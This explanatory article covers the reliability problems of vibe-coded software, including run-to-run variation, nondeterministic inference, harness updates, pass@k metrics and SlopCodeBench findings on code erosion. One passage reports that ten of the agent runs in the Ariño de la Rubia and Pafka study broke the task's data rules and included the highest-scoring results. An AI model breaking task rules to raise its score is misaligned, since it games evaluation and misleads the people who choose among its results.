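# Reliability problems of vibe-coded software and the architectural remedies proposed for them

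## What vibe coding is and what reliable software requires

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person describes a program in ordinary language, a large language model writes the code, and the person accepts or rejects the result by running it, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. People with no training in programming use the method to make applications they could not otherwise build, and professional developers use it for small scripts, prototypes and some production work. A program made this way often works when its owner first tries it, but whether it keeps working as the owner requests more features depends on properties of the code that the owner does not examine.

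### The term and its boundary

Karpathy's post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, describes a way of coding in which programmers "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every edit without reading the diffs (the lines that an edit adds and removes) and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

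As the term spread, many people dropped that qualification and now use the term for any programming with AI. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on the practice, reports that the post drew about 4.5 million views and that Collins English Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year for 2025. Willison had already objected to this broader use in March 2025, arguing that if a person has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to somebody else how it works, the activity is software development, no matter who or what typed the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, calls the supervised kind "agentic programming", in which a model may write every line but the programmer reviews the code and looks after the program's internal structure.

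In practice the line between vibe coding and supervised work is blurry, and unread code carries the same risks whatever the method is called. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said that they always check generated code before using it. That seems inconsistent with forgetting that the code exists, though "checking" could mean running the code as well as reading it. The only respondents who reported never checking were non-developers. Some supervised work has also become more like vibe coding. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison reported that the two practices had started to converge in his own work.

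### How common it is

People now do most of this work with coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself. The best recent figures on their use come from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), for which the software company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide and weighted the answers to match the developer population. Between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily.

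That number includes both developers who read every line and those who read none, so it is an upper limit on vibe coding among professionals, and it leaves out everyone who does not program for a living. The evidence on vibe coding in the strict sense is much weaker. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 72% of developers in a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said vibe coding was not part of their development work, but that was in July 2025, and these tools change quickly. Fawzy and colleagues screened 665 candidates on a website that recruits paid research participants, and 386 said they vibe coded, but this sample does not represent any wider population.

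### One cycle, in a small blogging application

The example here is a blogging application where people register, publish posts and comment on one another's posts. It is a simplified version of Conduit, the blogging platform specified by RealWorld, a public benchmark with over a hundred implementations in different technologies. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) uses Conduit as its case study for a new way of structuring software.

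The owner of the blog works with a coding agent, which consists of a model that only produces text and an ordinary program called the harness. The harness sends the model the owner's request and a set of standing instructions. If the reply contains a command, such as one to open a file, change some lines or start the application, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is done, or until something comes up that only the owner can settle. The model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the request, the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of earlier commands. Context is limited, so in all but small programs the agent works from only the part of the code that it happens to have opened.

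Suppose registration and posts already work, and the owner types a request to let readers comment on posts. The request doesn't specify who may delete a comment or what happens to the comments when their post is removed. Nobody checks the request for such gaps, and the model fills them, usually without pointing out the choices it made.

The agent then opens some files, writes a comment form, adds a table to the database and perhaps alters the code that displays a post. It may run the application to see whether it starts. The owner accepts the diff without reading it, so no person has looked at the edits, including any to code unrelated to comments.

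The owner then tries out the feature by opening a post, typing a comment and seeing it appear. This is the only human check in the cycle, and it covers one path through one feature with one person logged in. Nobody checks whether new users can still register or whether one user can delete another's comment.

If the comment does not appear, the owner complains, often by pasting in the error message, and the agent makes another round of edits. Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers rely on this kind of reprompting more than professionals do, and more often give up on a fault because they cannot understand the code. If the comment does appear, the owner moves on to the next request. Either way, the next round of edits starts with no record of which behaviour the owner has accepted and the agent must preserve.

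Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, express the person's part in this loop as two functions:

H_req : D → I

H_eval : O → {0, 1} × F

The function H_req turns requirements D into instructions I, and H_eval takes an output O and returns a verdict, accept or reject, together with feedback F. In vibe coding, the O that the owner evaluates is what appears on the screen during the trial. Two versions of the comment feature that look alike therefore get the same verdict, even if one lets any visitor delete any comment.

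### Modules, specifications and tests

Programmers had ways to guard against such faults long before language models wrote code. One is to divide a program into modules, each of which the others use through a defined boundary. The blog might have a module for users, one for posts and one for comments. Meng and Jackson trace the idea to David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision, such as the form in which the program stores its posts. The programmer can then change that form without changing any other module.

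A few years later Stevens, Myers and Constantine called the opposite condition coupling, meaning the degree to which changing one module forces or risks changes in another. If the comment code reads the posts table in the database directly, renaming a column in that table breaks comments. This problem predates vibe coding. In the few public RealWorld implementations that Meng and Jackson examined, code for articles regularly bypassed the intended boundaries to use the data structures for users or tags. But a programmer who reads the code can see the coupling grow, while the blog's owner sees the same web page whether or not the modules are coupled.

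A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from how the code does it, for example "Only the author of a comment may delete it". Meng and Jackson remark that "specifications are back, even if they are now called 'prompts'". Prompts only partly resemble specifications, because a prompt typically describes the next change, while a specification also covers everything that should hold after the change, including old features.

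A test is a small program that checks a piece of the specification by running part of the software on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. For example, a test might register a user, log in with the right password, and check that the login succeeds. Tests are the usual defence against regressions, faults in which a change breaks behaviour that worked before, because the computer can repeat every old test after every edit. But they detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The standard test suite for RealWorld doesn't check that the person deleting a comment is its author, and Meng and Jackson noticed the omission in their generated version only when they tried it by hand.

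Vibe-coded projects have tests about as often as other small, young projects do. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose creators described them as vibe-coded. It found test files in 52.8% of them, compared with around 90% of popular projects. In a control group of projects with similar age, programming language, activity and popularity, the share was 57.0%, a difference well within chance, though some of the controls may be vibe-coded but not labelled as such. The share among vibe-coded projects is also rising quickly. It reached 72.2% for those created in October and November 2026, possibly because agents now tend to write tests unprompted.

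However, test files do nothing until someone runs them. Many teams have a server run the tests automatically whenever the code changes, but only 101 of the 335 projects (about 30%) had a configuration for this that even mentioned tests. Hora and colleagues did not assess how good the tests were, and tests can miss mistakes when an agent writes both them and the code. If the model wrongly took the owner's request to mean that anyone may delete a comment, a test based on the same reading will pass.

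### Three requirements and three failures

Meng and Jackson observe that much software, whoever wrote it, is "illegible", meaning that its code does not correspond directly to the behaviour a user observes. They argue that illegibility and weak modularity together make software fall short of three requirements.

- **Incrementality** is the ability to deliver a small addition by making changes in one place. Adding comments to the blog should mean writing a comments module and connecting it, with the code for registration left alone.
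- **Integrity** means that additions leave earlier ones intact. After comments arrive, people can still register and publish.
- **Transparency** has two sides. While building, one can see what an edit changed. While the program runs, one can see which actions took place, for instance that deleting a post also deleted the eleven comments under it.

These requirements are not specific to language models, and Meng and Jackson think human programmers would gain as much from meeting them. But they hold that models make the failure to meet them harder to tolerate. They describe vibe coding as a practice whose "results are unpredictable", which soon runs into limits of complexity, and in which "each new coding step risks undermining previous ones". This description is one sentence near the end of a paper that proposes a remedy, and they offer little evidence for it. They support the complaint that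 suggested patches break existing features by citing a study of experienced open-source developers using the tools of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. They cite nothing for their remark that tools which generate whole applications often get stuck. The description is best treated as three claims to test.

Two people who send the same request for a comment feature, or one person who sends it twice, can get programs that differ in ways a short trial does not reveal. For example, deleting a post might also delete its comments in one program but leave them in the database in the other. According to the entry on Fowler's site, the same randomness also affects work within a single project, where a request to improve one feature can introduce errors into code that should not have changed.

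Another problem is that growing programs become hard to extend, a failure of incrementality. If the agent adds tags, then followers, then notifications to the blog by patching whatever code is nearest, later requests involve changing more files, and the agent has to load more of them into its context. The Fowler entry says that code of this kind is difficult to modify "even for an LLM", though it allows that stronger models may eventually cope with it.

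The remaining claim, about integrity, is that new changes break features that worked. For example, the owner asks for posts to show their author's display name, the agent changes how the application stores users, and everyone who registered before that day can no longer log in. The owner tries the new display and sees nothing wrong, because they are already logged in.

These failures can make one another worse. Coupling makes the blog hard to extend and also puts more of its existing behaviour at risk with each edit. If the owner responds to a broken login by asking again, the new code comes from the same variable process. Poor transparency delays discovery because the owner cannot readily tell from the code what it does, and may first learn that login is broken from a reader who cannot get in.

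## Variation between runs of the same request

Suppose the blog's owner asks the agent to "let users delete their posts", dislikes where the button is, discards the result and sends the same request again. The second program may differ from the first in more than the button's position, partly because many different programs would satisfy the request. Other reasons are how a model produces text and changes to the agent that the owner cannot see.

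### Choices the request leaves open

The words "let users delete their posts" don't settle who may delete a post, what happens to the comments under it, or whether deletion is final. Each of these programs satisfies them:

- Only the author can delete a post, and the application then erases the post and its comments permanently.
- The author or an administrator can delete a post, and its comments stay visible under a notice that the post has gone.
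- Only the author can delete a post, and the application keeps a hidden copy for thirty days in case the author wants it back.

Even if each of the three questions has only two reasonable answers, there are eight possible programs. All eight would pass the owner's test of deleting one of their own posts and checking that it disappears.

Many benchmarks remove this source of variation by spelling out every detail, as a written specification would for the blog. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real open-source projects, instead uses short requests of the kind one engineer might send another. A sample bug report has 549 characters. Snorkel AI compares it with an instruction from another benchmark that has 5,888 characters and prescribes what a function should return when its input is empty. The two describe different tasks, so their lengths are only roughly comparable,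 but results on fully specified tasks probably understate the variation a vibe coder sees.

When a request omits a fact, the model may make one up. Uddin (2026), *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three models write small safety calculators for building sites from 150 prompts. Another model had composed these prompts in the style of three kinds of user. The safety-manager prompts cited the relevant regulation, and 64.7% of the resulting scripts relied on invented values, such as a soil type the prompt hadn't mentioned. The share was 82% for the foreman prompts and 87.3% for the site-worker prompts, the last of which were informal and left out necessary numbers. Uddin's standing instructions told the models to fill in missing values, so the absolute rates mean little. The difference between users is more informative because the instructions were the same for all of them.

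### Random choice of tokens

Even a complete request can produce different code. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for every token that could come next, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature setting. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 86.9%, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 45.3%. If the top token began a line of code that erases a post's comments and the second began a line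 that keeps them, about one run in five at temperature 1 would keep the comments.

Each token becomes context for the next, so a small difference between runs can grow. It can grow faster in an agent, because a different token may lead the agent to open a different file, and everything it writes afterwards depends on what it found there.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 runs to study how runs of the same task come to differ. They combined three models with two harnesses and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent has resolved each issue. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one agent at its usual temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth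 token.

### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much as before when they tried the obvious remedy of setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Runs still diverged, but later, at a median of token 56 for the same agent. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning about a bug was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run the agent looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

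These splits between runs come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks.

Sources disagree about why the order changes from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the scheduling of parallel calculations on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects that explanation on the grounds that repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time. It attributes the change to batching instead. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects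 how the chip divides up its sums, so the reply to one customer depends on how busy the server is.

In an experiment supporting this, Thinking Machines sent a large model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical up to the 103rd token. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which may explain why a provider would hesitate to adopt it.

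Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size to measure the effect on accuracy. On easy programming problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and less than 0.4 points in a more precise 32-bit one. On competition mathematics, it reached 9 points for a model that reasons at length before answering. Long reasoning gives rounding differences more chances to affect the answer, and coding agents also produce long outputs.

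The problem still occurs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) describes a test in which the output for one prompt diverged from the usual answer at token 58 when the prompt was processed in a batch of eight. The answer stayed the same in three other batch settings, so the test confirms that the effect exists but doesn't show how common it is.

### Changes of wording

People rarely send the same words twice. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which changes that preserve meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalization, substantially affected models' performance. Uddin's informal prompts fit this pattern, but they also contained less information, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of missing facts.

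In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a benchmark for the web framework Ruby on Rails, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task phrased like a report from a security test, while its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. Kryukov and Petrov suggest that the older model misclassified a security task as a security problem. This is plausible, but they do not report testing it by giving the model the same task in plainer words.

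### New versions of the model and the harness

The agent itself may also have changed since the last request. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, July 2026) notes that most command-line coding agents update themselves or press the user to update. Qwen Code, the harness the study examined most closely, had about ten releases a week. Users who notice that an agent has got worse usually blame the model.

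To isolate the effect of the harness, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one fixed model on their own server and changed only the version of Qwen Code around it. They tested 35 successive releases on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice per release, for a total of 3,500 runs. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%, and showed no significant trend over time. Token use did rise significantly, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of over 70%. Two releases a day apart both solved 26% of tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens. The changes responsible had passed all of the project's automatic checks because none of those checks measured how well the agent worked.

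The two runs of each task agreed on success or failure 87.7% of the time, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the differences in score between releases reflect real changes in the harness. This conclusion seems too strong. By a rough calculation, disagreement on 12.3% of tasks implies that chance alone would give each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Among 35 identical releases, the highest and lowest scores would then typically differ by about ten points, compared with the sixteen observed. The finding about cost is much better supported.

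Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed their agent versions and model names in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, but they note that the provider of a hosted model can also change the software behind its name at any time. After such a change, the blog's owner would still see the same product name and prompt box.

### Two ways to count success

An average success rate does not indicate how consistent an agent is, so researchers increasingly report two further figures. One is the chance of success at least once in k tries, written pass@k. The other is the chance of success in all k tries, written pass^k. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

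pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each try has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³ = 51.2%. The 51.2% also applies to three different requests in a row if each has the same independent chance of success, so the owner who asks for comments, then tags, then followers has only about an even chance that all three features will be built correctly.

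An agent is more likely to solve some tasks than others. If it always solved four fifths of its tasks and never solved the rest, it would score 80% on both measures. The tests below fall between that extreme and the one where every task has the same odds. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, two models trained for coding, on SWE-bench Verified. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. Kryukov and Petrov gave Fable 5.1 three tries at each of 21 Rails tasks, and their totals imply that it solved 18 or 19 of the tasks on all three tries.

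| Model | Source | Tries | Average per try | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Sonnet | *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | Kryukov and Petrov | 3 | 92% | 95% | 86% or 90% |

If every task had been equally hard for Devstral-2, it would have solved about 99% of them at least once and only 10% every time. The actual gap is much narrower because the model reliably solves or reliably fails many tasks, and the variation is concentrated in the rest. *AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern when it ran one agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed fifteen scenarios every time, never passed one, and had mixed results on the other sixteen.

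The strong result for Fable 5.1 comes from small, self-contained tasks. Senior SWE-Bench is harder, and since July 2026 it has also reported both measures over three tries. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 34.7% of tasks to the required standard on a single try. Fable 5 came first on both three-try measures. Each model had solved 33 tasks, but only 13 were common to all three, so models with the same average solved quite different sets of tasks.

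Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the most intensive recent study of repetition. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Switching to a larger model improved the average score, but comparing one run of each model would still have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time, so trying two coding tools once each reveals little about which is better.

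Repetition can also help, but success at least once in k tries is useful only to someone who can tell which try succeeded. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reliably got a better program by keeping the best of three attempts, provided that they first rejected any attempt that broke the task's rules about data. Only ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, but they included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a person choosing by score alone would have picked one of them.

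### Silent failure

That is difficult when a program fails silently, meaning it runs without an error but does the wrong thing. In the blog, a delete button might remove a post from the page but leave it readable at its old address.

In Uddin's construction-safety study, the three models wrote 450 scripts. Uddin ran each one in isolation and had another model judge whether its calculations met US workplace safety rules. 85.3% of the scripts ran, but only 46.7% both ran and were correct. So about 45% of the scripts that ran failed silently, producing wrong calculations without an error. Some, for example, calculated a scaffold's capacity with a safety factor of two where the rules require four. Running without errors was a poor sign of quality, since GPT-4o-Mini had the highest share of scripts that ran, at 94.7%, but about 56% of those were wrong.

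These rates are not a reliable guide to current agents. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and each wrote its script in one attempt, with no chance to run and correct it. The judge also relied on its own knowledge of the regulations. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 scripts and largely agreed with the judge, but neither was a safety specialist. The weakness of the check still applies to stronger models, because a script with the wrong safety factor looks just like a correct one when it runs.

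### What a fixed random seed would change

A language model's random draws come from a procedure that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the output is fully repeatable if the seed, the model, the context, the decoding settings and the details of the arithmetic are all fixed. Fixing the seed alone does not make a working agent repeatable, because a database or web page can change between runs and the provider may use a different batch size.

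Perfect repeatability would help track down faults, but it would not make the code correct. If the first run produced a blog in which any visitor can delete any post, every later run would produce the same blog. The most repeatable setting is also not necessarily the best one. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same harness, though Devstral-2 did equally well at both of its settings.

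If a fixed seed removed all variation between runs, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once would equal the share it solves every time. For an agent that now succeeds on 80% of tries, both would be around 80%, because a fixed seed selects one of the possible outcomes for each task, whether or not it is good. The agent would fail on the same fifth of tasks every time, and sending the same request again would no longer help.

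## How code becomes harder to extend as an agent adds features

As the agent adds tags, followers and email notifications to the blog, it can satisfy each request and still leave the program harder to change. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that earlier shortcuts add to later changes. Human teams accumulate it too, but the blog's owner doesn't read the code and so can't see it building up.

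### How patches accumulate

One function in the blog builds the page for a post. When the owner asks for comments, the agent adds lines to this function to fetch and display them. Tags need a few more lines. To let authors restrict posts to their followers, the agent adds a branch that checks who is reading and another that hides the comments from readers who can't see the post. These edits are easy because the function already has access to the post and the reader's identity. Dividing the function into parts would mean changing working code to prepare for requests that may never come.

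To add notifications later, the agent first has to work out which lines of code run for each combination of post, reader and setting. It often has to do this from the code alone, because it no longer has the conversation in which it made the earlier choices. If it can't tell, the safest-looking edit is to add another branch.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, built a benchmark around this process. One of its problems asks for a command-line tool that searches source code, and reveals the requirements in five steps:

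1. Search Python files for exact text or for patterns of characters.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code, with placeholders that can stand for any element.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

Under the first specification, the agent must ignore everything except Python files, so the shortest correct program has Python built into its search code. That program needs rewriting at steps two and five, whereas one that handles every language through a common interface needs only a new component each time. No programmer could foresee the later steps either, and building for languages that nobody has asked for is often wasted effort. Step two is a better test of judgement, because by then the agent knows that the list of languages can grow and can either reorganize the program or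 add a branch. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues print, a single function had reached 117 lines by step five and handled every kind of rule inside one loop.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 problems of this sort, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the folder as it left it, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what an outside user would observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The tests are hidden, so the agent gets no feedback on its mistakes and no hints about how to organize the code.

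Most earlier benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, start from code that people wrote, so the agent benefits from their design and never has to extend its own. SlopCodeBench is closer to vibe coding because the agent builds on code it wrote earlier. But its specifications are much more detailed than anything the blog's owner would type, and nobody complains when a feature fails.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, only in Python to limit the cost. No model passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem.

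### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself at each checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's total complexity that sits in functions already too complex. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a CC of 1, and each decision, such as an "if" or a loop, adds 1. A function f then has a complexity mass, and erosion compares the mass of the complex functions with the total:

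mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result.

Suppose the blog had only three functions. The one for logging in has a CC of 4 and 16 lines, which gives a mass of 4 × 4 = 16. Registration has a CC of 6 and 25 lines, for a mass of 30. The function that displays a post has a CC of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200. Only this last function is above the threshold, so

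Erosion = 200 / (16 + 30 + 200) = 0.81

If the agent split the display function into three pieces of similar size, each would have a CC of 7 or 8, and erosion would fall to zero. The split might improve the code if one piece handled comments, one handled tags and one handled access. But erosion would fall just as far if the agent split the function at arbitrary points, so that a change to comments still involved all three pieces. Erosion therefore measures one common symptom of poor structure but not coupling between functions.

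The other measure is verbosity:

Verbosity = (lines that are wasteful or duplicated) / (all lines)

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing resources. Over eight checkpoints, the tool's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the options typed after a command. By the end, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of calling a shared function.

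### Comparison with human projects

Some increase is normal in any growing program, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. Agent code had an average erosion of 0.68, twice the 0.34 of the projects' current versions, and was 2.3 times as verbose. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.33, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents with only the best-known software. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects with enough history.

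Orlanski and colleagues add that agent code eroded about five times as fast per step. That figure is harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a large feature to a small program, while the step between two sampled commits in a mature project may change a tiny fraction of it. The fairest comparison would have been with human programmers attempting the same 36 problems, but Orlanski and colleagues report no such attempts. A high verbosity score also doesn't always indicate carelessness. The widely used library Transformers is about as verbose as the average agent program because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

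### Asking for cleaner code

One remedy is to tell the agent to write better code. Orlanski and colleagues tested this on three OpenAI models with two prompts longer than the baseline, which asks only for a program that meets the specification. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, including huge functions, heavy nesting and single-use variables. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve its quality. The strict score in the table is the percentage of checkpoints at which the program passed every test.

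| Model | Erosion: baseline | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Strict: baseline | Strict: anti-slop | Strict: plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The prompts produced much cleaner code from the start but had little effect on how fast it got worse. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

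The anti-slop prompt forbids several of the patterns that the measures count, so some of the gain may come from the agent avoiding those patterns without designing the program any better. From the second checkpoint on, the prompt also instructs the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the reorganization that would slow the decline. That instruction can't fully explain the decline, because the code also deteriorated under the plan-first prompt, which includes an instruction to reorganize.

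The cleaner code did not pass more tests. GPT-5.5 got 18 checkpoints fully correct with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29 without it, but this compares a single run of each, and results vary between runs with the same setup.

### Strict, isolated and core scores

SlopCodeBench reports correctness in three ways. A checkpoint counts towards the core score if the program passes the tests for behaviour that the new specification mentions or shows. It counts towards the isolated score if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests, including hidden ones for errors and unusual cases. It counts towards the strict score if the program also passes every test from earlier checkpoints.

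GPT-5.5 had the best strict score in the paper, at 14.8%. On 21 November 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, listed several newer models but not yet Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The effort level in the table controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
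| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 on the strict score by 32 checkpoints to 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The best core score has risen more, from 67.3% to 74.0%.

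Strict scoring can penalize one small mistake repeatedly. If the agent misses an edge case at the first of five checkpoints and never fixes it, all five count as failures, even if everything else is correct. The agent also has little reason to fix it, because it never sees the failing test. In practice, a user might complain about the bug or never encounter it.

The objection explains much of why the figures are low, since GPT-6 Astra's isolated score, which ignores earlier mistakes, is nearly twice its strict score. But the isolated score is still only 31.6%, so about two thirds of checkpoints had at least one fault in the new work itself. The agent usually built what the specification spelled out, with a core score of 69.4%, so most of those faults were in cases it had to work out for itself. The blog's owner, trying a new feature once, would see a success rate closer to the core score.

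### Whether eroded code is harder to extend

An agent can score low for reasons other than its earlier code, so comparing early checkpoints with late ones gives better evidence of whether code becomes harder to extend. Across the models in the paper, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold.

Technical debt would produce this pattern, but so would later checkpoints that were harder. A run that crashed also scored zero at every remaining checkpoint, which lowers the late figures. The pass rate on the hidden functionality tests fell much less, from 62.7% to 57.7%.

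Orlanski and colleagues tested whether a program's erosion at one checkpoint predicted its pass rate and cost at the next. The correlation was −0.018 with pass rate, which is practically zero, and 0.167 with cost. Line count predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The results changed little when the researchers varied the threshold for counting a function as complex or the weight given to length. The leaderboard fits this finding, since Opus 5.5 wrote more eroded code at medium effort than at extra-high effort but scored higher on all three measures at a quarter of the cost.

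In this benchmark, larger programs clearly cost more to extend, while the concentration of complexity in a few functions was a weak predictor of whether the next feature would work. Bad structure may still matter, since erosion, which measures that concentration, misses coupling such as that in the function split at arbitrary points, and eight checkpoints may be too few for the effects to appear. Size is also a flawed predictor, because programs are largest at the late checkpoints, which may be the hardest. Separating these causes would require an experiment in which agents start the same late checkpoint from a clean program and from a tangled one.

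Human judgements of quality also suggest that current models fall short. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change into their code. Solutions that fail an essential criterion score zero, and the rest earn a weighted score. Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says from its experience with Devin that models still struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of changes. The benchmark doesn't measure this ability separately, since its score combines it with many others.

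### Limits of context

A program's size matters to an agent partly because the agent's context is limited. At roughly ten tokens per line, a 100,000-line program comes to about a million tokens. The program's structure determines how much of that the agent has to read for one request. If the blog keeps comments in a separate module, a request about comments may require only that module and the interfaces of its neighbours. But the agent has to load all the code for comments, tags and access, whatever the owner asks for, if one enormous function handles all three.

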